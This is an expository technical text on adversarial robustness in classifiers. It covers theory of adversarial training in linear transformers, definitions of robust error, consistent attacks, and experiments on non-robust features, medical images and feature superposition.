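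Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each training step has to construct new attacks, and normally a developer has to repeat it for every new task. Kumano asks whether one round of it could work for many tasks. The linear transformer, introduced earlier, uses in-context learning, which means it learns each new task from the labelled examples in its input without changing its parameters. The adversary changes only the input to be classified, not the labelled examples.

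All tasks share one signal vector μ and one covariance Σ, but each task rotates them by a different random rotation. A new task therefore has the same difficulty and the same pattern of noise levels as the old ones, pointing in unfamiliar directions. The theory makes four assumptions:

- The signal vector isn't zero, and there is some noise in every direction.
- The ℓ2 budget is smaller than the length of μ.
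- The transformer has at least r layers, where r is the number of different noise variances among the directions in which μ has a component.
- The training loss is smooth, convex and decreasing, with bounded first and second derivatives, like the logistic loss.

The depth condition arises because each added layer expands the set of weights the transformer can apply to the new input. Given many examples, the transformer can compute the average of y·x, which approaches μ, and the average of xxᵀ, which approaches Σ + μμᵀ. The first layer can weight the new input by μ, and each further layer can multiply the weights by the second average once more. With L layers, the available weights are combinations of μ, Σμ, …, Σ^(L−1)μ.

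The robust Bayes classifier has weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, so it multiplies each component of μ by 1/(λ + τ), where λ is the noise variance in that direction. If λ takes r distinct values, a polynomial of degree r − 1 can match this function at all of them, so r layers are enough. Two layers are therefore enough for the earlier pair of features, one noisy and one quiet, and one layer is enough when all directions are equally noisy.

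Kumano's main theorem concerns a transformer that minimises the adversarial training loss over T tasks with N examples each, subject to a generous limit on the size of its parameters. On any task in the family, including new ones, its robust error exceeds the robust Bayes error by at most the order of

1/√T + 1/N.

This bound approaches zero only if both numbers grow. The hidden constant may depend on d, the depth and the distribution, so the bound doesn't determine how many tasks a problem of a given size requires.

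Even with unlimited tasks and examples, an ordinarily trained transformer of the same depth learns the weights Σ⁻¹μ, and its robust error stays above the optimum by a fixed amount whenever r is at least 2. If r is 1, as in the running example, these weights are already optimal under an ℓ2 attack, so adversarial training does not improve on them.

The main theorem assumes that training finds the best parameters. Kumano proves that gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches these parameters in a restricted case with two layers, r of at most 2 and only one trainable matrix. The proof also assumes that the parameters stay within a fixed bound during training.

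Robustness also requires more examples at the time of use. Kumano considers problems where μ has length of order √d, the noise variances stay bounded, and the attack removes all but a constant part of that length. For large enough d, one example per task brings the standard error within any fixed margin of the Bayes error. Doing the same for the robust error takes on the order of √d examples, regardless of depth.

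To see why, suppose there are 10,000 features with noise 1, μ has length 100 and the attack has length 98. The robust Bayes accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%. A classifier that averages 25 examples has a cosine of 0.98 with μ, so its signal is 98. The attack cancels almost all of it, leaving a robust accuracy of 52%. This rises to 84% with 50 examples and 93% with 100. On unaltered inputs, a single example already gives a signal of about 71, more than enough for near-perfect accuracy. The number of examples needed for robustness grows like √d, as in the result of Schmidt and colleagues, but for a different reason. In their model, heavy noise obscures most of μ, while here the estimate is good but the attack is so strong that even small errors in it matter.

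Kumano tested the theory on simulated tasks with 100 features and r = 10. With 40,000 training tasks and 100,000 examples in each, a ten-layer transformer essentially reached the robust Bayes error after adversarial training but stayed far from it after ordinary training. A two-layer transformer also came close, so r layers are sufficient but not always necessary. A smaller experiment with 1,000 training tasks shows the effect of the number of examples.

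| Examples per task | Ordinary training, standard | Ordinary training, robust | Adversarial training, standard | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |

More examples made the ordinarily trained transformer more accurate and less robust, as we would expect if it were approaching the ordinary Bayes classifier. But its robust accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 to 16 points in the last two rows.

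Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with the usual softmax attention to tell pairs of image classes apart, and tested them on classes they had not seen in training. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and standard accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. The attacks altered a compressed summary of each image (its principal components), so these figures aren't comparable with those for attacks on pixels.

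The theory relies heavily on all tasks sharing μ and Σ. Because every task has the same noise levels and budget, the right value of τ is also the same, and the transformer can store it in its parameters during training. It then has to learn only the directions from the clean examples. If noise levels varied between tasks, it would also have to infer from those examples how much robustness each task needs, and Kumano leaves that case open.

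## Does the attack exploit a mistake, or evidence the classifier is right to use?

As shown earlier, moving every feature by twice its mean towards the other class makes an input follow exactly that class's distribution. In the running example (10,000 features with mean 0.03 and noise 1), this typically turns odds of 66 million to one in favour of the original class into the same odds against it. The Bayes classifier therefore chooses the other class, as should anyone who knows the distribution and sees only the altered input. Its answer counts as an error only because the input keeps the label it had before the attack.

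The classifier is right to change its answer only while attacks are rare. If most inputs that looked like class −1 were class +1 inputs that had been altered, +1 would be the better answer.

A learned classifier is also vulnerable because its weights differ from μ, and an adversary can exploit the difference without changing the evidence for the true class. We need a second definition of robust error to distinguish this vulnerability from the previous one.

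### Two definitions of robust error

Let h(x) be the classifier's answer to an input x, c(x) the true class of x, and x′ the altered input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three ways to define a successful attack:

- Prediction change: h(x′) differs from h(x), the classifier's earlier answer.
- Original label: h(x′) differs from c(x), the true class before the attack.
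- True class: h(x′) differs from c(x′), the true class of the altered input.

The definitions agree if the classifier is right on every unaltered input and no permitted change alters the true class. Robust accuracy, as used so far, compares the prediction on the altered input with the original label.

The original label is the right standard when the label is a fact that tampering with the input doesn't change. Altering a patient's gene readings doesn't cure the patient, and a spam email is still spam after the sender rewords it. The true class is the right standard when the input determines the label. A few pen strokes can turn a 3 into an 8, and a classifier that still outputs 3 is wrong. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) describes the difference as one between sensitivity to corrupted inputs and fidelity to the target function.

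Measuring error by the original label requires only a labelled test set. Error by the true class is usually impossible to measure, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, because nobody has labelled the altered inputs. But using the original label can count a perfect classifier's correct answers as errors. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping one of those bits changes the correct answer, so the true function has a robust error of 100% under the original-label definition. They prefer the true-class definition, under which a perfect classifier never errs.

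The original label isn't always the stricter standard. Suppose the inputs are random bits, the true class is 1 only when five particular bits are all 1, and the classifier outputs 1 only when those five and 95 others are all 1. An adversary needs nearly 50 flips on average to cause an error judged by the original label, but only 2.5 to cause one judged by the true class, because setting the five bits to 1 changes the true class while the classifier almost always still outputs 0. Diochnos and colleagues prove that such a gap arises whenever the classifier requires many more bits to be 1 than the true rule does.

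In the Gaussian model, the same input can come from either class, so the closest thing to a true class is the more probable one, which is the Bayes classifier's answer. Two classifiers can therefore rank differently depending on whether they are judged by the original label or by this true class. In the earlier example with one strong feature of mean 2 and 10,000 weak ones of mean 0.03, suppose the adversary shifts only the weak features, each by 0.06 toward the other class. The odds against the original class are then typically about 22,000 to one, so the Bayes classifier changes its answer, while a rule that uses only the strong feature doesn't. The strong-feature rule is right by the original label but wrong by the true class, and the reverse holds for the Bayes classifier.

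Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, prove that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness disappears if we take the Bayes classifier's answer as the true class. Any classifier that minimises standard error plus a multiple of the adversarial error measured this way is a Bayes classifier. The same result holds with the original labels if inputs almost never fall within ε of the boundary of some Bayes classifier. Gaussian classes violate this condition for every positive ε, because their distributions overlap everywhere.

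This removes the conflict found by Tsipras and colleagues only for tasks where the input determines the label. If someone alters a patient's gene readings, the hospital still misdiagnoses the patient, because the disease has not changed. It is unclear whether photographs meet this condition. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies suggesting that it fails on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ changes above 0.1, which are larger than those usually allowed.

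### Attacks that leave the evidence alone

An accurate classifier can be fragile even when errors are judged against the altered input's true class. Diochnos and colleagues prove that if each input consists of 10,000 random bits and a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, an adversary who flips about 117 bits can raise the error rate to 50%. This holds for every task and every classifier with that initial error rate.

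A consistent adversarial attack changes a classifier's answer without changing the evidence for the true class. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) works out when such attacks exist for linear classifiers. In the Gaussian model, the log odds are 2μᵀx/σ², so a change δ to the input leaves them the same only if δ is orthogonal to the true weights (μᵀδ = 0).

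Let ŵ be the learned weights. Since μᵀδ = 0, the effect on the score is the same if we subtract any multiple of μ from ŵ:

ŵᵀδ = (ŵ − νμ)ᵀδ, for every number ν.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the right-hand side is at most ε‖ŵ − νμ‖₁. The adversary can reach the smallest of these bounds but can't exceed it. If D is the smallest value of ‖ŵ − νμ‖₁ over all ν, a consistent attack on the input x exists exactly when

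εD ≥ |ŵᵀx|.

For an ℓ2 budget, D is the length of the part of ŵ perpendicular to μ. The condition for an unrestricted adversary is the same, but with the full norm of ŵ in place of D. If ŵ points exactly along μ, as it does for the Bayes classifier, then D is zero and no consistent attack exists at any budget.

For inputs from a single normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, the share open to a consistent attack is

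2Φ(εD / √(ŵᵀΣŵ)) − 1.

In the two-class model, the scores centre on ŵᵀμ and −ŵᵀμ instead of zero. By the same reasoning, accuracy under consistent attacks is Φ((ŵᵀμ − εD) / σ‖ŵ‖₂).

In high dimension, the learned weights must align extremely closely with the true weights to give much protection. Suppose the noise is equal in all directions, a typical input has length 1, and the adversary can move it an ℓ2 distance of 0.1. If the cosine of the angle between ŵ and μ is 0.5, a consistent attack exists for 61% of inputs with 100 features and for practically all inputs with 10,000. With 10,000 features, the share is still 84% at a cosine of 0.99 and falls to 11% at 0.9999.

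Vilucchio and colleagues separate two causes of imperfect alignment: an algorithmic gap, where a better method could have found better weights from the same data, and a statistical gap, where even the best method could not. A penalty on the dual norm of the weights can reduce D, which is one reason to expect robust training to help.

Their definition is strict because it requires the evidence to stay exactly the same. An attack that reduced the odds from 66 million to one to barely better than even would leave the more probable class unchanged, but it wouldn't be consistent. The error from consistent attacks is therefore a lower bound on the error from attacks that preserve the true class.

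### An attack through useless features

Suppose there are a million training examples and a million features, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and 10,000 of the features are useful, with mean 0.03. Each useful mean is then 30 standard errors from zero. A classifier that weights every feature by its estimated mean has an accuracy of Φ(9/√10), or 99.8%, close to the Bayes classifier's 99.87%.

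The weights on the 990,000 useless features are pure estimation error, with an average size of about 0.0008, compared with 0.03 for a useful feature. On unaltered inputs, the errors these weights cause mostly cancel. An adversary can make them add up by moving each useless feature by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by 990,000 × 0.0008 × ε, or about 790ε, without changing the evidence for the true class. The typical score is 9, so moving each useless feature by about 0.011, or about 1% of the noise in a feature, reverses a typical answer.

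| Change to each attacked feature | Learned classifier, useless features attacked | Bayes classifier, useless features attacked | Bayes classifier, all features attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 99.87% | 99.87% |
| 0.005 | 94.5% | 99.87% | 99.4% |
| 0.01 | 64% | 99.87% | 97.7% |
| 0.02 | 1.6% | 99.87% | 84.1% |
| 0.03 | below 0.01% | 99.87% | 50% |

The best consistent attack would also make small, balanced changes to the useful features, but these reduce the change needed by only about 1%.

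Suggala and colleagues prove a general version for a linear classifier with the correct weights on the k useful features and weights of ±1/√(d − k) on the useless ones. If the noise is 1 and μ is long enough, the classifier's error on unperturbed inputs is within two percentage points of the Bayes error. Yet an adversary who can change each feature by 2‖μ‖₂²/√(d − k) can cause errors on at least 95% of inputs, using only changes that don't alter the Bayes classifier's answer. For the sizes in this example, that change is 0.018.

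If the number of useless features grows as fast as the number of examples, the attack gets easier. With 100 million examples and 100 million features, of which the same 10,000 are useful, accuracy on unaltered inputs is still 99.8%, but a change of 0.0011 reverses a typical answer.

Here, though, the weakness comes from the learning method. A cut-off at six standard errors would keep all the useful features and almost certainly none of the useless ones. A consistent attack would then have to change each useful feature by more than 1, a hundred times as much as before. With only 10,000 examples, as in the earlier version of this problem, no cut-off separates the useful features cleanly from the useless ones, so some of the weakness would remain.

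### The effect of extra parameters

Useless features add parameters the classifier doesn't need, which might suggest that larger models are always more fragile. Vilucchio and colleagues test this in a setting where the label depends on d hidden variables, the learner sees p noisy features made from them, and the adversary alters the hidden variables. They measure overparameterisation by p/n, the number of features per training example.

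With robust training tuned to each setting, and over a moderate range of p/n, they find that extra features leave the number of errors caused by consistent attacks about the same or raise it slightly. But the total number of errors under consistent attack falls. That total is the number of errors made without an attack plus the number the attack causes, so the extra features must reduce the first by more than they raise the second. More training data reduces both the attack-caused errors and the total.

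Both trends eventually reverse as p/n grows without limit, because the learned weights lose their alignment with the true ones and accuracy approaches chance. Total error then rises, while the attack causes fewer errors because there are fewer correct classifications for it to overturn.

A two-layer neural network trained on the same kind of data showed the moderate-range trends as the number of features rose from 1,000 to 16,000. In tests built from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, attacks again caused more errors as p/n rose, but total error rose or fell depending on the amount of data. Whether extra parameters help therefore depends on which errors matter and how far the model is from the extreme.

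### Is the best classifier itself vulnerable?

For real images, nobody knows the true weights or even the true distribution. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, therefore generated realistic images from distributions they knew. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to each class in datasets of face photographs and handwritten digits, then sampled new images from the mixtures. This let them compute the Bayes classifier and attack it alongside trained ones. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the classifier's prediction.

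Their theory shows that the Bayes classifier can be robust or fragile depending on the shapes of the classes. It is robust if both classes have the same small noise in the directions that image content doesn't use, and fooling it then takes a change of about half the distance between the classes. It is fragile if one class has almost no noise in some direction while the other varies in every direction.

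For instance, suppose both classes have mean zero along one direction, but the noise has standard deviation 0.001 in class A and 1 in class B. If nothing else distinguishes them, a class A input moved by 0.004 in that direction is more probable under class B, and the Bayes classifier changes its answer. The new answer is right when judged by the true class, even though nobody could see the change to the input.

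Richardson and Weiss built 15 datasets of the symmetric kind, on which the Bayes classifier is robust. Convolutional networks trained on these datasets were accurate but fragile on all 15. The table gives the average ℓ2 change needed to fool each classifier that tells smiling from non-smiling faces. In these images, changes below 1.5 are almost invisible and changes of about 3 are obvious.

| Classifier | Average change needed |
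|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 3.14 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |
| Support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel | 2.23 |

The last classifier, which classifies an input by its distance from training examples, learned from the same data as the network. So a robust classifier could be learned from that data, and the network's fragility was a mistake. Wider and deeper networks did no better. Adversarial training made the networks robust at only one of the settings tried, where it also reduced accuracy a lot.

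The evidence is weaker for real images because the Bayes classifier is unknown. The same ranking appeared on real faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, but on CIFAR-10 the more robust support vector machine was on average 7% less accurate than the network.

Richardson and Weiss also conclude that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for fragility. For the Gaussian model, this conclusion depends on measuring changes to the input by their ℓ2 length. Against an ℓ∞ adversary, the Bayes classifier can be fragile even when the classes are symmetric, because spreading a signal of fixed ℓ2 length over more features shrinks the change needed in each.

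### What unlimited data can cure

In the running example, all the features are useful, so a consistent attack has to exploit errors in their weights. The table gives the change to each feature that lowers accuracy to 50% when the classifier weights features by their estimated means.

| Training examples | Unrestricted attack | Consistent attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.036 |
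| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.030 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 0.030 | impossible |

With 100 examples, nearly all of the vulnerability comes from estimation error. More data removes that part, and the change needed for a consistent attack grows like √n. But the change needed for an unrestricted attack levels off at 0.03, a change large enough to cancel the real difference between the classes.

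However, more data can't correct every mistake. Suppose the useless features in the million-feature example were always exactly zero. Their weights would have no effect on unaltered inputs, so many classifiers would be equally accurate. Gradient descent would leave those weights at their random starting values, because each update is proportional to the feature's value. Suggala and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, training from a random start can therefore produce a classifier that has the best possible standard accuracy but misclassifies at least 95% of inputs after tiny changes.

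Gourdeau and colleagues give a simpler example. If two bits are equal in every training input, no learner can tell which one determines the label. An adversary who flips one of them makes the two possible rules disagree, so any classifier the learner chooses has a robust error of at least one half under one of the rules. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the general point that even a Bayes classifier can have adversarial examples if the data leave part of the input space empty. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) excludes inputs outside the task's domain from its definition of adversarial changes, but this exclusion helps little if an adversary can submit such inputs.

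This may explain why Richardson and Weiss's networks didn't become more robust even when trained on up to a million images. Their symmetric images have very little noise in most directions, so a network can be far too sensitive to changes in those directions while losing almost no accuracy. They suggest explicit regularisation, meaning penalties that favour simpler classifiers. In the example with features that are always zero, a penalty on the squared weights would shrink the unneeded weights to zero, because the training loss doesn't depend on them.

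## Do trained networks depend on many weak features?

If trained classifiers resemble the Gaussian model, an ordinary classifier should spread its weight over many input features that are each slightly correlated with the label, and a robust one should drop those features. Adversarial perturbations should also contain usable information about the class, because in the model the most damaging perturbation moves an example towards the typical values of the other class. Researchers have tested these predictions on handwritten digits, photographs and medical images. The results mostly agree with the model, but some researchers attribute them to how networks store features internally.

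### Telling fives from sevens

Tsipras and colleagues examined the weights of two linear classifiers trained to tell the digits 5 and 7 apart in MNIST images. Each classifier had one weight for each of the 784 pixels. They trained one in the ordinary way and the other against an adversary who could change each pixel by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They measured a pixel's usefulness by its correlation with the label, defined as the absolute value of the average of y·xᵢ. In the Gaussian model, this average is the feature's mean μᵢ. An adversary can lower it by ε, so they expected a pixel to help a robust classifier only if its correlation was at least about 0.2. As expected, the adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels with correlations below a cut-off, while the ordinary classifier used even pixels with very small correlations.

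| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy, training images | 98.38% | 94.05% |
| Robust accuracy, training images | 13.69% | 76.05% |
| Standard accuracy, test images | 92.10% | 70.05% |
| Robust accuracy, test images | 14.95% | 74.65% |
| Sum of absolute weights, ‖w‖₁ | 41.08 | 13.69 |

At least one of the published test accuracies for the adversarially trained classifier must be wrong. They are 74.65% robust and 70.05% standard, but robust accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy, because the adversary may leave an image unchanged. The preprint and the conference version give the same numbers, so it is unclear which is wrong. The number 13.69 also appears in two unrelated places, which may be another error. Robust accuracy rises substantially on both training and test images, so that gain probably doesn't depend on either error.

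Tsipras and colleagues then ranked the pixels by correlation and trained ordinary classifiers on only the top ones. Beyond a certain point, adding weaker pixels raised standard accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. Ordinary training on a few pixels gave better robustness than adversarial training on all the pixels. This is similar to the earlier result in the Gaussian model, where an extra penalty removed useless weights that adversarial training had kept.

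Tsipras and colleagues point out that some of the small correlations may be due to chance. MNIST has roughly 12,000 training images of these two digits, so the standard error of a pixel's correlation is at most about 0.01. Chance could therefore explain weights on the weakest pixels, but not on pixels with correlations of 0.05 or 0.1.

The pattern of weights is only modest evidence for the model. Adversarial training of any linear classifier penalises ‖w‖₁, so we should expect it to remove weights on weak inputs whatever the data. The pixel selection is more informative because it shows that weakly correlated pixels in real images add both accuracy and fragility. But a deep network computes its own features from the pixels, and testing those requires a different method.

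### Removing fragile features from a dataset

Ilyas and colleagues count any number computed from an image as a feature. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on unaltered images, and a useful feature is non-robust if an adversary can reverse the correlation within the budget. In the running example (10,000 features with mean 0.03 and noise 1), the adversary lowers the average of y·xᵢ from 0.03 to 0.03 − ε, so every feature is non-robust once ε exceeds 0.03.

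Nobody can list a network's non-robust features and delete them from photographs. Ilyas and colleagues instead built new CIFAR-10 training images that keep only the features a robust network uses:

1. Train a network adversarially. Its last hidden layer contains the features from which it computes its answer.
2. For each training image, pick another image at random, regardless of class.
3. Adjust the pixels of the second image by gradient descent until the robust network's features for it nearly match those for the first.
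4. Give the adjusted image the label of the first image.
5. Train a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way.

Because the starting image is chosen at random, its other features are unrelated to the new label. As long as step 3 doesn't change those features, they don't help the new network predict the label. On the original test images, the new network was accurate both with and without an attack, although its training data included no attacked images. When Ilyas and colleagues used an ordinary network in step 1, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

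Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with several attack strengths. Their attacks aimed at one chosen wrong class, so the robust accuracies may be somewhat higher than under an attack that could aim for any wrong class.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack of 3/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
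| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary, images built from an ordinary network's features | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, images built from a robust network's features | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

The "robust" dataset therefore gives protection against weak attacks but almost none at the usual budget of 8/255. Crawford and colleagues cite two 2023 papers that found a similar shortfall. One of them, by Li and colleagues, concluded that robust features alone aren't enough to make a network robust.

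Crawford and colleagues argue instead that the new network doesn't use robust features. They repeated the construction with the new network in place of the robust one, and the resulting images looked like those built from an ordinary network. Their explanation is that a robust feature can be a combination of many non-robust ones. If so, a dataset built from robust features still contains the non-robust ones, and a network trained on it in the ordinary way learns them.

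This would be impossible in the Gaussian model, where features are separate coordinates. If we set the mean of every weak feature to zero, a learner with enough data gives those features almost no weight. The experiment with photographs shows that changing the data can change how fragile a network is, but it doesn't separate robust from non-robust features as cleanly as Ilyas and colleagues intended.

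### Learning from attacked images

The other experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tests whether attacks contain usable class information. They trained an ordinary network and chose a target class for every training image. They changed each image slightly so that the network assigned it to the target class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting photographs look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

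They chose the targets in two ways. One version draws them at random, so the visible content of an image has almost no relation to its label. The other uses a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog as a cat, so the visible content predicts the new label perfectly but is misleading on the test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
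| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment, they got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, compared with 10% for guessing.

The second network recognises unaltered cats, so the changes that make the first network classify a dog as a "cat" must include patterns that real cats also have. If the attacks exploited only quirks of the first network, the second would have learned those quirks and failed on unaltered photographs.

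The Gaussian model gives the same result in the earlier example, with one strong feature of mean 2 and 10,000 weak ones of mean 0.03. Suppose an adversary moves every feature by 0.06 towards a target class, and we relabel the input with that class. A learner with unlimited data then weights each feature by its average product with the new label.

- With random targets, the original class has no relation to the new label, so only the attack contributes and every average is 0.06. The learner adds up all the features equally, which gives 99.87% accuracy on unaltered inputs.
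- With the opposite class as the target, the strong feature has an average of −2 + 0.06 = −1.94, and each weak feature has −0.03 + 0.06 = 0.03. The learner reads the strong feature backwards, but the weak ones outvote it often enough to give 92% accuracy.

Fixed targets lower accuracy in both the model and the photographs, because the visible content works against the learner.

The random version is weaker evidence than the fixed version because an attack can also shift robust features slightly towards the target, as with the strong feature's average of 0.06 in the example. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh, who found that a network could get a small amount of accuracy from this shift. In the fixed version, the robust features still point mainly to the wrong class.

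The experiment also helps to explain why attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. Attacks built for the original network more often fooled the designs that learned more from these images, as we would expect if those designs rely on the same fragile features.

### Attacks with no usable class information

In a response to Ilyas and colleagues, Preetum Nakkiran showed that their account is incomplete. Nakkiran's method searches for a change to the input that makes one network give the target answer while a group of separately trained networks of the same design keeps giving the original one. Such changes exist, and they don't help another network learn. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with attacks of this kind, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed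 ones.

In the Gaussian model, this corresponds to the consistent attack through useless features described earlier. The attack exploits weights that arose by chance from one training sample, so another learner can't use it to classify unaltered inputs.

Ilyas and colleagues accept the construction and say that their results don't rule out other causes of fragility. They also say it supports their view, since other networks can't learn from attacks that don't transfer. The open question is how common each kind is among the attacks that standard methods find.

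To measure this, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and compared the copies' average output before and after the attack. They divided the change by the typical difference in output between unaltered images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the attack shifts the copies' output about as much as switching to an image of the other class would. Attacks that score near 0 affect only the network they were built for, and the paper calls these adversarial bugs. The table gives the share of successful CIFAR-10 attacks with a score below 0.1.

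| Attack | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly every successful attack on an ordinary network also changes the output of the copies. These figures cover only the attacks that a standard method finds. Methods that search for bugs, such as Nakkiran's, can also find them at larger budgets.

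The shares at small budgets probably overstate the number of bugs, because a weak attack can succeed only on images for which the network's top classes are nearly tied. In the running example, changing every feature by 0.0005 shifts the log odds by 0.3, so it reverses only near-ties. Any copy of the Bayes classifier would change its prediction too, but its probabilities would move so little that the score would be about 0.06. The attack would therefore count as a bug under this measure, although it uses only useful features.

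Two other results are better evidence that bugs are a separate weakness. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to attacked images. Ordinary attacks still produced the target answer 95% of the time, but 86% of the images attacked with Nakkiran's method were again given their original answer.

The other result comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. This training greatly reduced the share of bugs but didn't make the shared features more robust. When Crawford and colleagues used only the copies to choose the direction of an attack, they needed an average change of 0.013 (about 3/255) to fool the network itself, with or without sharpness-aware training. They needed 0.051 (about 13/255) for adversarially trained networks.

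### Medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five medical tasks in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, because photographs of animals and vehicles might contain unusually many fragile patterns. The images came from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical datasets, and included CT scans, X-rays, ultrasound and tissue slides. For each task, they attacked the correctly classified training images with a budget of 4/255 and random targets, trained a new network on the relabelled images, and tested it on unaltered ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which weights all classes equally, however rare.

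The new networks did much better than chance on all five tasks. Their accuracy was 59.2% on tissue slides (PathMNIST), against 11% for guessing, and 81.6% on pneumonia in chest X-rays, against 50% for guessing. Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so slight shifts in robust features could account for some of this accuracy.

They also trained robust networks, and tested all the networks on images altered by blurring, noise, contrast changes, compression and other corruptions.

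| Task and training | Unaltered images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Across the five tasks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 points. It improved accuracy on corrupted images in every task except pneumonia. Under a strong attack with a budget of 4/255, the robust networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy, while the others kept almost none.

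If non-robust features are useful, we would expect the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The losses on corrupted images are harder to reconcile with the Gaussian model, where random changes to many features mostly cancel. A blur or a change of contrast alters neighbouring pixels in the same systematic way in every image, so its effects need not cancel, and it can remove a fine pattern entirely. The fragile features of these networks are therefore vulnerable to some ordinary changes as well as to an adversary.

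The study used images of only 32 by 32 pixels and one type of convolutional network. The corruptions were artificial, and Mouton and colleagues didn't train the ordinary networks to withstand them. Such training could reduce the robust networks' advantage on corrupted images.

### Do attacks exploit crowded representations?

A rival account locates the cause of adversarial vulnerability inside the network. A layer with 500 dimensions can store at most 500 features in perpendicular directions, but it can store many more if the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This works because few features are active in any one image.

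The cost is interference. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ of length 1, the reading for feature j is

aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vⱼᵀvᵢ).

The sum is small on ordinary images, but an adversary can make it large by slightly activating many features that overlap with the target. For example, if 1,000 features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.05, raising each activation by 0.02 adds 1 to the reading for "cat", as much as a fully active cat feature would. As in the Gaussian attack, many small contributions with coordinated signs add up, but here the features need not be evidence for the class.

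*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. In small artificial networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension. The paper made only cautious claims about how much this explains in practice, and noted that some convincing explanations of adversarial examples don't involve superposition.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them and became more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features were stored in opposite pairs. Conversely, making the networks more robust through adversarial training reduced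 the number of features they stored per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet18 image classifiers trained to resist attacks of various strengths. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first one's activations from a few features at a time. It reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. But this is an indirect measure, and they had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed too.

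Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made the mechanism precise for classification. In their artificial task, each input contains some evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. A linear network must compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. They prove that the best ℓ2 attack from class j to class k changes the inputs in proportion to

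Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ),

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and wₖ is the direction from which the network reads class k. The attack therefore also changes the evidence for unrelated classes whose directions happen to overlap with wₖ − wⱼ.

An attack counted as successful only if the correct answer stayed the same. A network with one dimension per class could compute the totals exactly and resist every such attack, so in this task the compression alone causes the fragility. Attacks found by gradient methods had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. That agreement is weak evidence, because in a linear network the predicted attack is the gradient of the score difference.

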